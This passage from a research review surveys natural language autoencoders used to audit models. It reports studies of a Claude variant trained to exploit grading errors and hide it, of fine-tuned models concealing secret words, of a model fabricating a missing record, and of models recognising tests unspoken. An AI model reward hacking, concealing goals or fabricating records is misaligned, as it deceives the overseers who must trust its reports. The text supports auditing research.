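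Using the reward throughout training worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The one trained with the reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is true but less informative.

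The reward also doesn't directly improve the claims that are hardest to check, which are those about the model's inner state. Opus was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize them, so a verbalizer could become very accurate about texts without becoming any more reliable about what the model does with them.

### Better reconstruction, worse descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training continued. On five tests where they knew what an activation should encode, scores rose for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. For example, Opus 4.6's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

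Bazzani and Mossing used tests closer to the work of an auditor, someone who investigates a model for hidden knowledge or misbehaviour:

- **Unspoken knowledge.** Do the descriptions reveal an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written?
- **Influence of a hint.** Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, can a judge tell from the description whether the mark was the cause? The researchers establish the right answer by removing the mark and asking Qwen again.
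- **Fabrication.** Qwen can't complete a clerical task because a tool is broken, and it invents the missing record. Does the description of an activation in the invented passage indicate that the record is fake?

They also tested whether descriptions revealed a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, or a concept added to the activations. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400 rounds, scores for mathematical methods and historical periods fell even as reconstruction kept improving. The hint and age scores stayed about the same, while scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the training.

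Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the vector. This is plausible because a description has limited space, and a mathematical method may account for only a small part of an activation's variance. The two papers used different models and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But the decline means that the fraction of variance explained isn't a reliable guide to when to stop training.

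Bazzani and Mossing improved the verbalizer's results on several tests by giving it activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. Combining this input with the brief accuracy reward improved most scores, but not those for hints or the ages of blog authors. The activations may contain little information about either.

### Vectors that no text produced

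If the verbalizer only recognised familiar texts, it should fail on vectors that no text produces. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made such vectors from analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". They then checked whether the verbalizer's description of the result included "queen".

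The test covered about 30,000 combinations on each of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions included the answer, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Activations from later positions gave weaker and less consistent results.

Association could explain some of these successes, because a description of "Baghdad" might mention Iraq without any vector arithmetic. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore looked separately at analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never included the answer. Descriptions of the combined vector still included it 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizer evidently responds fairly systematically to a vector's direction, at least for simple relations between single words.

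### Does the verbalizer read the activation or its own memory?

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained this version to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

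This result is useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions were faithful translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from the altered model itself, which had already learned about the grading errors from invented documents, so some of the information could have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. An auditor may not care about the source as long as the conclusion is right, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what a particular activation encodes.

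Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this problem by applying an original model's autoencoder to versions of the model that were each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, such as "ship" or "moon". They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same position and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most versions, at least one of several descriptions included the secret word, although the verbalizer had never learned which word was secret.

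They also checked how often each word appeared in descriptions of versions with other secrets. Most words were much more frequent in the right descriptions, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often for every version, so finding those two words in the right descriptions is little evidence that the method worked. On words held back from training, further training on differences raised the share of descriptions with the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

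These results are better than the zero scores in Li and colleagues' test, but the methods and tasks differed. A verbalizer only has to recognise the word "moon", which it has already learned, whereas Li and colleagues' models would have had to produce facts involving invented names they had never encountered.

An autoencoder trained on one model doesn't work for every fine-tuned version of that model. Reconstruction got no worse, and often improved, for lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word. The autoencoder was unusable for Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

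In a harder test, an automated grader tried to identify three kinds of harmful training, such as training on bad medical advice. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for an older method that needs no training. An auditor who could only question the models scored 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the format of a text, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, if at all.

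### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to treating accurate reconstruction as evidence that a description explains an activation. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the words in the first part alone, so the second part, which explains what the activation is for, could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate.

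The same problem arises with the two-dimensional vectors used earlier to illustrate variance explained, where (2, 1) represents a sentence about animals that contains "not". Those two facts are enough to rebuild the vector exactly. We could add to the description that the network will use "not" to reverse its answer, or that it will ignore "not". At most one of these additions is true, but a reconstructor that uses only the topic and the "not" returns (2, 1) in both cases. To find out which is right, we have to change the second coordinate and see whether the network's answer changes.

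Such additions can affect the reconstruction, and then the verbalizer does get credit for them. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the credit depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original, not on whether the addition is true. They also note that the deletion experiments tested only claims about the text. No one has shown that true claims about the model's processing improve reconstruction more than false ones.

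The objection is right about the score, but identifying an activation and explaining it can overlap. If an activation encodes a word that the model plans to write, naming that word both helps identify the activation and predicts what the model will do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such a case.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, descriptions of its activation included "rabbit", the word it would normally use to end the next line. The researchers edited a description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a vector Δ. They then changed the model's activation to

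h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. If α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half of the time, and some of the lines it produced were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the copy made from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it did work on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The edited copy was therefore not a sufficient replacement for the activation in Opus, even though the difference between two copies could influence the rhyme.

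A second experiment reduces the concern that the added vector simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. Opus was asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited descriptions to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty, without telling the model which number to write. Adding the resulting vector at a single token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. The setting is fragile, though, and the original behaviour doesn't seem to occur through Claude's public interface.

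Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. The model could respond to it even if the original description had misrepresented the activation. The random vector doesn't rule this out, because it carries no instruction. A better control would be a "penalty" vector made from descriptions of an unrelated text. If that worked equally well, the experiment would provide little support for the original description. Still, the two experiments are a stronger test than a reconstruction score, because the model's behaviour could have contradicted the prediction.

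Experiments are harder to interpret when a description attributes a belief to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests without writing that it did. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if at least one description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate was 4% for real coding sessions, and the two sessions counted were both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

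Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that the model is being tested. More realistic prompts would change all of these together. They propose testing a sample of such claims by editing them and steering the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and a reader should treat it as unverified.

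### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

A description could be accurate and still add nothing to what an investigator could learn from the conversation itself. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, from the descriptions than from the text with almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model didn't report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator with a stronger model might not need the descriptions.

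Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the descriptions help a strong reader explain a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 replies about the range of a function that generates random numbers. Its parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" didn't set the highest number the function could return. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the names had caused it.

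The researchers collected 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma. About half changed the model's behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and the others changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would make a difference, once with the conversation alone and again with access to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

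None of the tools helped. Across different settings, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, and every confidence interval included zero. Giving Opus the descriptions for every token of shorter conversations didn't help either. Some descriptions improved its predictions, but others were misleading or left out what mattered, which offset the gains.

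The descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions contained an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of cases. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a list of what is present may be enough to rebuild an activation without any account of causes.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much the descriptions had contributed to earlier investigations. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data, where questions had been translated into English and answers left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour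 and three others to two older Claude models, without providing any activations or descriptions of them. In every case, the cause reported earlier was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. These cases therefore aren't strong evidence that the method finds explanations nobody would otherwise consider, though the descriptions may still help an investigator choose among the guesses.

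The prediction test covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change, and in practice anyone could make the edit and observe its effect instead of predicting it. A strong reader could also usually find the cause in the conversation. By contrast, a secret word learned in fine-tuning can appear in the description of an activation without appearing anywhere in the conversation.
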